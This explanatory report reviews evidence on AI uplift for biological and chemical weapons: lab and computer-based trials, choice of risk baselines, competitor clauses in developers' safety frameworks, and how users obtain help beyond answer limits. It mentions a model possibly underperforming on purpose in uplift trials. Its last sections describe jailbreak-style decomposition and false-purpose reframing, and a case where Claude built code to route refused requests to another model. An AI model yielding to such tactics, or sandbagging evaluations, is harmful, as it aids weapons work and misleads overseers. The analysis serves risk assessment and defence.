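The pooled estimate is useful, but it is weaker evidence than the registered result because researchers who choose an analysis after seeing the data can unintentionally pick a favourable one. However, the other statistical models that Hong and colleagues tried gave broadly similar pooled results.

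The trial's main problem was that the tasks were much harder than Hong and colleagues expected, which lowered its *statistical power*, the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if that effect exists. They had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, and about 75 people per group would have given them 90% power to detect that difference. Only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. At that rate, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the *odds* of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) and 73% power to detect a tripling.

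The internet group had five successes, so the AI group would have needed at least 13 to pass the researchers' test, a success rate more than two and a half times as high. The trial could easily have missed a doubling of the rate. It would almost certainly have detected a fivefold increase, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as their example of the smallest effect that would cause concern.

Subject experts and *superforecasters*, people with excellent forecasting records, had expected success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the present risk somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* adds that forecasts of biological risk converged after people saw the results and each other's answers.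 The forecasters also thought that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a later trial found a fivefold uplift. They presumably expected risk to rise less than skill because would-be attackers usually face other obstacles too.

### Lack of practice or wrong advice?

The trial seems to confirm that AI does not replace practice. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them.

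But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) identifies another cause, based on the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. To assemble DNA, participants first had to choose the right pieces and a method of joining them, which took no manual skill. Sixty people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. Many of the 56, however, had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination of pieces and four more used the wrong method. That left only 29 people with a design that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

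The success rate in the hands-on part could thus have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), about twice the 21% (12 of 56) that the original count implied. The higher figure may be too high, because people who got the design right may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, about half of the 60 had a design that could not have worked, however good their laboratory work was. Because the analysis covers only the AI group, it does more to explain why people with AI failed than why they did no better than people without it.

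Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, so a repeat of the trial could find more uplift. That is plausible, but the newest models still make mistakes in this kind of work. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can design similar laboratory procedures in full. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest system in the test, passed 27% of the time when developing a full procedure, and it did not solve 14 of the 50 tasks in ten attempts. Most failures were near misses, and few came from missing basic knowledge. An experienced biologist would have caught the near misses in a routine check, which a novice would probably not know to make.

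Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that a lack of laboratory experience offers poor protection because the simplest ways of misusing biology require only basic skills. Hong and colleagues' results partly support them. Growing cells was thought to be hard to learn without a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it alone. However, fewer than one in fifteen people completed the whole core sequence, even with a fully stocked laboratory. Participants also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project.

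### Novices at a computer

AI helped novices far more when the work was entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people tasks from eight *benchmarks* (standard sets of test items). Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with AI and with the internet alone. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, did longer programming and design tasks, typically one each.

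Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but the interval is for an odds ratio, and the 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio too. Dividing the two accuracy rates gives about 3.4, which is still a large gain.

One of the benchmarks was the Virology Capabilities Test, the set of troubleshooting questions on which o3 had outperformed 94% of experts. Each question requires picking out all the correct statements from a list, so even specialists score low. Novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI, compared with 22.2% for experts who had the internet but no AI. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. On the fourth, a molecular biology test, the experts scored 32.5% and the novices 25.3%. The experts had only 15 to 30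 minutes for each question, so these results may overstate how well the novices did relative to the experts.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On the molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of novices who used them. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult academic questions, where people with AI outscored even the best model. That result is less impressive because a few participants discovered that the questions were posted online.

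AI also made no clear difference in a long virology design task, where people scored 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave everyone the most important scientific paper on the subject. If so, much of AI's value in the other tasks may have come from finding and sorting information. The evidence from this task is weak, however, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

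Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty overcoming the models' safeguards, and concluded that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. That conclusion is too strong, because the participants mostly asked for help with difficult science questions, and answering such a question is not necessarily a failure to block help with a weapon.

### Creating a plan and revising one

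The earliest controlled trials, in 2024, had participants write attack plans and are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI had 50 biology experts and 50 students work with or without GPT-4 and found at most a mild gain, which was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. RAND divided 15 teams in a similar way and found no significant difference in how viable their plans were, but it used models from the summer of 2023.

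By 2025 the gains were larger. When Anthropic asked novices to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, those with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without AI, and those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as high. Each group had only eight to ten people, so these ratios are rough.

Anthropic has also tested biologists with doctorates. According to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the model multiplied their scores by 1.97 on a written task about reconstructing a virus. The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial with 33 such biologists, who averaged 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone. Scores with AI were about 1.7 times as high, a statistically significant difference.

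These trials are the best evidence that experts also benefit from AI. But the ratios compare scores, so they do not mean that an expert becomes almost twice as likely to succeed. Even the best plans in the Mythos Preview trial were not fully workable. Anthropic was also testing its own models.

Gupta and colleagues ran the largest planning study, with 527 participants across the four CBRN fields. Earlier studies were hard to compare because they defined novices, tasks and uplift differently, so the researchers wrote a list of *Threshold Exceedance Criteria*. The criteria define in advance who counts as a non-expert, which stages of an attack a plan must cover and how large a gain must be to count. Specialists then scored the plans without knowing which ones a model had helped to write.

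The study separates two kinds of help. *Generative uplift* is the gain from using the model to create a plan from scratch. The study measured this by comparing people who had the model from the start with people who had only a search engine. *Revisionist uplift* is the gain from using the model to improve an existing plan. To measure this, one group wrote plans without the model in a six-hour session, then improved them with the model in a four-hour session.

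The distinction is useful because a real attacker may already have a plan that isn't working. In at least one field, the model had significant effects on both new and revised plans, but in opposite directions. The measure of revisionist uplift is flawed because nobody revised a plan without the model, so part of any improvement may have come from the four extra hours of work.

Gupta and colleagues count uplift as material only if at least one score rises by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of its scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological field met this threshold, and they describe it as only "slightly above". They attribute that result mainly to gains in creating plans and say little about revised ones. Biology showed the least uplift of the four fields. In chemistry, the model improved the practical side of the plans people revised, but it did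 not improve the science in their plans.

The model may have helped in the other fields even though uplift there was not confirmed. The researchers compared many scores, so they made each test stricter to avoid false positives, and stricter tests also miss more real gains. However, a model can give good instruction without producing much uplift, as in chemistry, where specialists rated 69% of the model-assisted work as expert-level or better.

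### Why tests, plans and laboratory work disagree

| Trial | Participants | Task | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Questions and problems on a computer | About 5% correct | Just over 17% correct |
| Anthropic (Mythos Preview) | 33 biologists with doctorates | Written procedures | Score of 0.37 | Score of 0.64 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 people with little training | Written attack plans | Comparison group | Material gain only in the radiological field |
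| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory work | 6.6% completed the core tasks | 5.2% completed the core tasks |

Zhang et al. and Hong et al. both gave participants models from mid-2025, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, so better models cannot explain why the results differed between computer tasks and the laboratory.

Part of the explanation is that an expert has written the test question, using the right terms, including the relevant facts and making sure it has a correct answer. In the laboratory, a novice has to notice that something is wrong and describe it well enough for the model to help. Hong and colleagues found that 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a picture would often have been the easiest way to describe a problem. But participants who used AI more, or sent more pictures, were no more successful at growing cells, so more use alone would probably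 not have been enough.

Mistakes also matter more in laboratory work than on a written test. A student who answers 19 out of 20 questions correctly gets 95%, but one wrong step out of 20 can ruin an experiment. As with the stages of an attack, the chances multiply, so someone with a 95% chance of getting each of 20 independent steps right has only about a 36% chance of getting them all right. Repeating a failed experiment helps only if people can work out what went wrong.

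The best way to use AI may also differ between computer tasks and laboratory work. On the computer tasks, novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, which makes sense when a model knows more than its user. In the laboratory, the models often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without it, but their requests were correct no more often.

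Written plans cover a whole project, but nobody tests whether they work. Gupta and colleagues asked specialists to score each stage of a plan as if all earlier stages had succeeded. This makes it easier to see where the model helped, but a plan can score well on most stages and still fail. The specialists also estimated each plan's overall chance of success, and those estimates look too high. Only about 3% of known chemical plots led to 100 or more casualties, yet the specialists gave the model-assisted chemical plans an average chance of success of at least 11%. Since the study confirmed no material uplift in chemistry, the model is unlikely to account for most of that gap.

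Of these methods, a laboratory trial comes closest to the real danger, but its result could be wrong in either direction. Hong and colleagues' participants had a stocked laboratory and did not have to hide their work, which made their task easier than an attacker's. They also had only eight weeks and could not study at home or ask anyone for help, which made it harder. METR acknowledges in its post that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI outside them. For novices, the laboratory result should still count for more than the computer results, because the computer tasks leave out the part where most people failed.

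### The missing trials

No published trial has measured what novices can do in a laboratory with models from 2026. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning trial in which novices used either Beam, the company's new model, or Kimi K3, another recent model. The results were not statistically significant, and laboratory trials were still under way. The trial mainly tested how much more Beam helps than a model people can already use, so even a clear result would not have established how much AI helps compared with the internet alone.

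Trials are slow compared with AI development. According to METR's post, four new frontier models came out while Hong and colleagues' trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the post's $2.9 million estimate for LAB-Bench, a well-known biology benchmark. The main obstacle was finding skilled staff, since four people had to work on the trial for more than a year. The post suggests running such trials about twice a year and using the results to check whether cheaper benchmarks are reliable. Adding another model to a running trial costs little.

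Nobody has published a controlled trial of experts in the laboratory either. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that specialists would mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, while experts from neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Experts are also better at noticing bad advice, which greatly hindered the novices in the DNA task. If this ability matters as much as it seems to, experts could gain more than novices in the laboratory, even though novices gained a lot on tests.

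There is some indirect evidence that AI can improve skilled laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made a common laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient. That figure measures the change in the procedure, and it is weak evidence of uplift unless we know how much experts would have improved the procedure in the same time without the model.

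Trials with experts would be much harder to run, since experts are harder to recruit than novices and new work is harder to grade. The trials would also need closer oversight, because a successful team might discover something dangerous.

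## Compared with what should extra help be counted?

Most of these trials compared people who had an AI system with people who had only the internet. But someone refused by one chatbot can now try another, so internet access alone is no longer the only reasonable baseline. A company's choice of baseline can determine whether its model counts as dangerous.

Suppose a company has promised stronger safeguards for any model that at least doubles a novice's chance of completing a test task, and 30% of novices succeed with its newest model. The table compares that result with three baselines, using invented figures. One baseline is an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

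| Baseline | Success with the baseline | Difference | Ratio | Stronger safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A search engine | 10% | 20 points | 3.0 | Yes |
| The company's model from last year | 25% | 5 points | 1.2 | No |
| The best open-weight model, with its safeguards removed | 28% | 2 points | 1.07 | No |

A health ministry deciding how many vaccines to stockpile would want the first comparison, because it needs to know how much the danger has grown since people relied on search engines. The last comparison is more useful to a company deciding whether to block an answer, because it indicates how much blocking would achieve. Both figures are legitimate, but a company that publishes only the smaller one tells people very little about the danger they face.

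A model's *marginal risk* is the risk it adds to a baseline, while *total risk* also includes the baseline risk. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, because catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate total risk well. But they object to using a competitor's model as the baseline, a practice that at least six companies had built into their safety frameworks in some form by October 2025.

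### What developers use as the baseline

OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry measures a model's extra help against a baseline of unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used a baseline without generative AI, according to METR. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends a similar baseline for risk estimates, starting with the risk when nobody uses language models and then working out what the models add.

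A baseline fixed in the past stays the same whatever competitors release. But it becomes harder to reproduce in a trial over time, and eventually every good model may exceed it. It would then no longer help a company distinguish one model from another.

Other companies allow for newer alternatives. Microsoft's framework explicitly includes open-weight models in the comparison, and Amazon's refers to "existing tools", which might include them. Meta counts a model as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" an attack, meaning that the attack would not happen without that particular model. This test is very permissive. If two companies released equally capable models in the same week, attackers would not need either one in particular, so neither would count as critical.

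The comparison can change from one release to the next. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it gave more weight than usual to what they would add to existing technology, because it could not fix or withdraw them afterwards. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares them with models such as DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2. OpenAI also trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology, and reports that even this version did worse than o3, which it had rated below the High threshold.

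By May 2026 another developer was using gpt-oss as part of its baseline. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), an assessment under Meta's framework, found that the model it tested did no better on biology and chemistry tests than gpt-oss-120b and two other open models. In November Reflection AI rated the biological risk from Beam as "Limited" because it considered the model's contribution "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline". Its planning trial compared Beam with Kimi K3, a later version of the Kimi model that OpenAI had used.

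### Does a limit only send people elsewhere?

The case against strict limits is that if a dangerous user can download an equally good model that refuses nothing, a closed model's refusal protects nobody, and honest users who don't want to run their own model get worse answers. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts closed models only about four months ahead of open-weight ones. It concludes that even the best safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive alternatives are freely available.

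RAND provided some of the best evidence for this view in 2026, when its researchers tested several open-weight models. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, said that the models' capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. She also cautioned that getting information from a model is one small step in the long process of carrying out an attack. Nobody has a good way to test how much a model helps with that whole process, so RAND's findings describe what the models can do and don't establish that they would make an attack succeed.

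How far open-weight models trail closed ones depends on the test. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that in August 2025 gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, acknowledges that K3 trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but says it beat Claude Fable 5 at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

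These figures may make the gap look smaller than it is. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer reveal much about newer models, which have improved mainly on difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real risks. Two models could therefore score almost equally on an older test but differ considerably on the work an attacker would find hardest.

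Even if the gap is only four months, a limit on the leading models delays wide access to each new ability by about that long. That may be enough time to fix a software flaw, but it is far too little to prepare a country for a pandemic. The limit also works better against some people than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says many users are likely to lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and that the main concern is highly motivated attackers. A limit on a popular chatbot may still stop impulsive people with little technical skill, who are also the most likely to need step-by-step help.

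Reviewers can test altered versions of an open-weight model before its release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This weakens a related argument, described in Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, that such reviews are pointless because attackers would use altered versions that officials had never tested. The larger problem is that few developers run such tests. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all their proposed evaluation standards, and most met none. A company that claims its model adds nothing to the open-weight baseline may therefore be comparing it with models whose dangers nobody has properly measured.

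### How small steps add up

If the baseline includes other AI systems, it rises whenever someone releases a better one. Suppose that 10% of novices succeed at a task with a search engine, and that each new model raises the success rate by a fifth over the best model already available. The rate goes from 10% to 12%, then to 14.4%, 17.3% and 20.7%. No model doubles the previous rate, so a company using the doubling rule from the earlier example would never have to add safeguards. If the baseline were the search engine alone, the fourth model would pass the limit, because it more than doubles the original 10%. After ten releases, about 62% of novices would succeed, but each developer could still say that its own model added little.

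The arithmetic behind this is general. If *p*₀ is the success rate without AI and *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the rates after each release, the steps add up to the whole increase:

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) + (*p*₂ − *p*₁) + … + (*p*ₙ − *p*ₙ₋₁) = *p*ₙ − *p*₀

If a rule treats each step separately, every step can be approved without anyone having approved the total. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect, and the Frontier Model Forum has warned of the same problem, which it calls "risk creep".

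Open-weight releases make the problem worse because nobody can take them back. The comparison can also go out of date after release, since other people may train the model further. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds minimal risk if it only copies abilities that are already cheap and accessible, but argues that a comparison on release day doesn't settle how much harm may follow. It proposes a new evaluation after certain later changes.

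A better rule would use two baselines. A fixed one, such as the internet without AI, would determine whether a model needs safeguards, and a current one would help decide which safeguards are worth their drawbacks. A company could then argue that a particular restriction is useless without claiming that its model is harmless.

### When a competitor is less careful

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor does not match them. OpenAI's clause, added in April 2025, applies if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

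Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 the company widened the exception, saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small, and said it would press the US government to regulate.

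Anthropic's clause could thus apply before the competitor had released anything or even passed the threshold, while OpenAI's requires a release. OpenAI also promised to remain more careful than the competitor, but that promise is weak if the competitor has almost no safeguards. Anthropic's promise to seek regulation at least addressed the total risk, though it depended on a government being willing to act. Anthropic's February 2026 policy partly avoids the need for an exception, since its strictest security measures are only a recommendation to the whole industry.

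Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make the judgements these clauses require. A company would have to know how capable its competitor's model is, how well that model's safeguards work and what would happen if it relaxed its own safeguards. Anthropic could not say for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed a threshold, and it has much less information about other companies' models. Relaxing safeguards may also raise total risk even when the competitor is careless, because more people will have access to a permissive model and because two models with different strengths can be more dangerous together than either is alone.

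European transport regulators also use competitors as a baseline, but they require a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept lower safety standards because a rival had killed more passengers. Under the AI clauses, one careless developer could give several others a reason to lower their safeguards at the same time.

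So far in 2026, OpenAI's public decisions have mostly gone the other way. OpenAI paused some training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the pause costly and said it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It called for common standards so that careful companies would not fall behind. The clause may not last. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting its framework.

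### Is the biological risk overstated?

People who think so have a strong case, and it relies mainly on experiments. AI made novices much better at answering biology questions, but Hong and colleagues could not show that it helped novices complete the laboratory work. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the same pattern across the evidence: models help a great deal with information and substantially with design, but their effect on the whole path to a weapon is low and uncertain, and it doesn't rise steadily from one model to the next. Guerra herself told Axios, in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), that most of the dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed.

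Restrictions also have a definite downside. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models help defenders find and fix weaknesses. On this view, limits burden many honest people now to prevent a gain in attackers' abilities that nobody has managed to measure outside written tests.

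The apparent absence of a major AI-enabled terrorist attack gives sceptics only weak additional evidence, because major attacks would be rare anyway. Capable open-weight models have been available for more than a year, and the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* still treats the first such attack as something to predict. But if a major attack happened every 20 years on average without AI, and AI doubled the rate, there would still be about a 90% chance of no attack in any given year.

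The case for precaution starts with how much harm a mistake could do. RAND's biosecurity strategy, published in August 2026, considers pandemics at least ten times as severe as COVID-19, and Guerra, in a RAND podcast (2026), points out that the 1918 influenza, which arose naturally, killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people. Some defences will take years to build, so RAND (2026) argues that waiting until the risk is undeniable would leave a dangerous gap between what AI can do and the defences against it.

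Disappointing laboratory results with mid-2025 models do not settle what today's models can do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that a newer model might recognise an uplift trial and perform below its real ability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the companies' suggestion that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely.

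The sceptics have better evidence about novices and the models tested so far. The argument for precaution is strongest where a decision cannot be reversed, especially releasing a highly capable model's weights. It is weaker for answer limits, which a company can tighten or loosen within days as evidence arrives. Precaution can also take forms other than withholding more information. Only three of the nine measures in RAND's strategy restrict access to information and AI tools. Another would expand the screening of biological materials and the customers who order them, which would remain useful even if chatbots had no answer limits.

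## How do people obtain help that no single answer would give?

An answer limit applies to a single reply, but a project can involve thousands of replies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Someone who wants more than the limit allows can split a forbidden task into requests that each look acceptable (*decomposition*), or make a request look acceptable by presenting it under a different purpose or setting (*reframing*). They can also collect the permissible parts of answers that a model has deliberately left incomplete.

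Some people don't need to break up their requests. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation of people who apparently just asked. Most of them wanted to know about poisons, and specialists later judged some of ChatGPT's answers accurate. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that, according to employees, a high-school biology student could have followed some of the instructions. The limit failed in those cases, whereas decomposition can work even if a model follows its limit perfectly.

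### Five answers of two units

Suppose a task needs 10 units of help and no single answer may contribute more than 3. If a user asks for the whole task, the model refuses. But if the user asks five questions worth 2 units each, the answers add up to 10 and each stays under the limit. A reviewer who checked the answers one at a time would correctly approve all five.

A stricter limit on each answer helps less than one might expect, because a user can ask more questions. Someone who gets *c* units of help from each answer needs *T* ÷ *c* answers to complete a task of *T* units. If the company lowers the limit from 2 units to 1, a user who needed five questions now needs ten, which may take another half an hour. Users with legitimate questions also get vaguer answers. Developers make the same mistake when they compare each new model only with the previous one, because they limit the increase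 at each step but not the total. To limit the total help a user gets, a company has to link that user's requests.

Real attackers divide their work. An Iranian user whom Anthropic banned was building software to spy on people inside Iran. Claude refused nine in ten of the user's openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into smaller sessions. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the divided requests, so outsiders can't calculate how much splitting the work helped.

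OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking operator who asked ChatGPT for malicious software. When ChatGPT refused, the operator asked for components that also have ordinary uses, and probably combined them elsewhere. OpenAI places such requests in a "gray zone", along with requests to translate a text or build a website, because they could be innocent or part of an attack.

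### What the arithmetic leaves out

The user in the numerical model is assumed to know which five questions to ask. A car owner who has never heard of a fuel pump will not ask about one, and someone who misses one question gets 8 units and does not finish the task. A general overview, which answer limits usually permit, partly solves this problem, but it tends to leave out details that matter in practice.

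The answers also have to be correct. If each of the five answers has an independent 90% chance of being right, all five will be right only about 59% of the time. A model that writes a whole procedure can make mistakes too, but it can check whether the parts fit together, which it can't do for a user who hides the goal.

Correct pieces of information are little use to someone who cannot combine them. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, many people with AI help chose a wrong combination of DNA pieces, even though they could describe their goal openly. A novice who had to disguise the goal would probably do worse.

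Finally, some help cannot be divided across several answers. If one essential piece is worth 4 units of help, a limit of 3 units per answer stops the task no matter how many questions the user asks. Answer limits therefore work best when they block an essential piece that people can't easily find elsewhere. Software has few such pieces, because programmers routinely build large programs out of small, harmless functions.

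All of this favours people who already have skill, and the published cases fit that pattern. Many of the Russian-speaking operator's requests required deep technical knowledge, and OpenAI found no evidence that ChatGPT gave him abilities he could not have got from public sources. Anthropic describes four cases of conventional weapons development in which the users already had expertise and access to hardware. One group, in northern Yemen, divided its work on software for guided weapons across many sessions. Claude blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

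Decomposition works poorly for novices, who are the main concern of most capability thresholds, and better for people who already need less help.

AI agents may change this by combining the answers themselves. Anthropic found that the attackers in a 2025 espionage campaign built a system that gave the company's coding agent small, innocent-looking tasks without their full context. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues cyber attacks, records about 30 targets. Building the system took skill, but using a copy may take much less, and Anthropic now reports that publicly available tools reproduce much of it. In biology, somebody still has to do the physical work.

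### What a partial answer gives away

Safe completions give users the permissible part of an answer, and that part can reveal something about what was left out. When GPT-5 answered the fireworks question with a calculation template but without the numbers, the reader still learned which numbers to look up, something a bare refusal would not have revealed.

A general answer can also save a lot of work. Suppose 1,000 approaches to a problem look plausible and only one succeeds. An answer that rules out 990 of them removes 99% of the search, even though it contains no steps or values. Judge Warren worried about this kind of help in the hydrogen bomb case.

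People can learn from what a model leaves out. If it explains most of a subject freely but becomes vague about one part, an attentive reader may guess that this part is important. This is one reason for a company to keep the finer details of its policy private, as OpenAI does.

A company can't remove this leak without making the answer less useful, because the template that helps a licensed fireworks operator also helps anyone else who finds the missing data. The leak matters little if the missing part requires years of practice, but it matters a lot if a textbook or a more permissive model can supply it. Yuan and colleagues graded each answer separately, so their results for safe completions do not measure what someone could put together from several answers.

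### A purpose that nobody can check

Reframing a request works when a model gives more help to people who state a respectable purpose. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that a China-linked attacker asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, to find weaknesses in a system the attacker had already broken into. Gemini declined, but after the attacker claimed to be taking part in a security competition, it gave information that could help exploit the system. The attacker later used the same excuse for other work. An Iranian state group pretended to be students or people writing papers on cyber security.

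Google notes that the same questions would have been harmless from a real competitor. Security competitions exist to teach people how attacks work, so honest entrants routinely ask about attacks. If an entrant and an intruder send exactly the same words, no classifier that reads only those words can tell them apart, however good it is.

A stated purpose is also weak evidence because anyone can make one up, and few attackers would leave out a claim that they knew would help them. Suppose that one in 10,000 people asking a certain question is an attacker. If every attacker claims a professional purpose and half of the honest users mention theirs, then about one in 5,000 of the people who make the claim is an attacker, which is twice the rate among everyone who asks.

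OpenAI's answer policy accounts for this problem by not allowing a good purpose to justify more detail. If a model followed that rule perfectly, users could not get more detail by inventing a profession, but real professionals would get no extra help either. Google responded to its cases by disabling the attackers' accounts and training Gemini and its classifiers to refuse such requests more reliably. However, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found attackers still using false professional roles the following spring.

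Even a sincere statement of purpose may be wrong. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most thought they were doing basic or defensive research because nobody had told them the programme's real aim. Such a researcher using a chatbot today could describe their work honestly and still mislead it.

### Five cases from biology

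Anthropic believes it was the first company to publish evidence that people may have used its products in developing biological weapons. Its September 2026 report contains five case studies of research that could support such weapons. The report describes the people involved as working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm. In all five cases, users tried to get around Anthropic's restrictions on who may use Claude or to hide the purpose of the research.

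| Subject of the research | What the users obscured | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| A mosquito-borne virus | Their location and the content of their requests | Blocked the first requests, but not later editing |
| Bird flu in mammals | Identity and location | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models |
| The virus family that includes smallpox | Identity and location, through a reseller | Allowed a complete grant application |
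| Animal venoms | Location | Very little |
| Bacterial and other toxins | Location, and the identity of some substances in progress reports | Very little |

The mosquito-borne virus case shows how people can use reframing to get help from a system's developer tools as well as scientific answers. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application seemed to come from civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude is not available. The developer had set up the platform to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. The developer presented a later version of this arrangement to Claude as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals, and Claude wrote much of the code for it.

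Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days and the research continued. Claude helped edit documents about the research that emphasised the functions the altered virus had lost, although the original proposal was for research that would add or enhance functions.

The limit seems to have had some effect in the bird flu case. Anthropic's classifiers block such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mainly clerical help with study design, ideas and data analysis. By contrast, in the smallpox-family case, Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole grant application, including the central hypothesis and experimental design, in about an hour. The application's stated aim was to weaken a virus, and the classifiers did not block the drafting.

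The classifiers also did little in the two toxin cases. Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, but the people in these cases were experts designing new compounds that might become either medicines or poisons. The company concludes that classifiers alone cannot both allow the benefits of such work and prevent the harm.

The five case studies are better evidence that skilled users hide who they are and what their work is for than that they divide forbidden tasks into harmless-looking parts. None clearly describes such decomposition, and the evidence for it comes mostly from cyber security and conventional weapons.

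Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity connected with institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. It called most of them "ordinary civilian science" and said some had notable dual-use potential. Scripps News described all 35 as involving potentially concerning activity, which overstates the finding.

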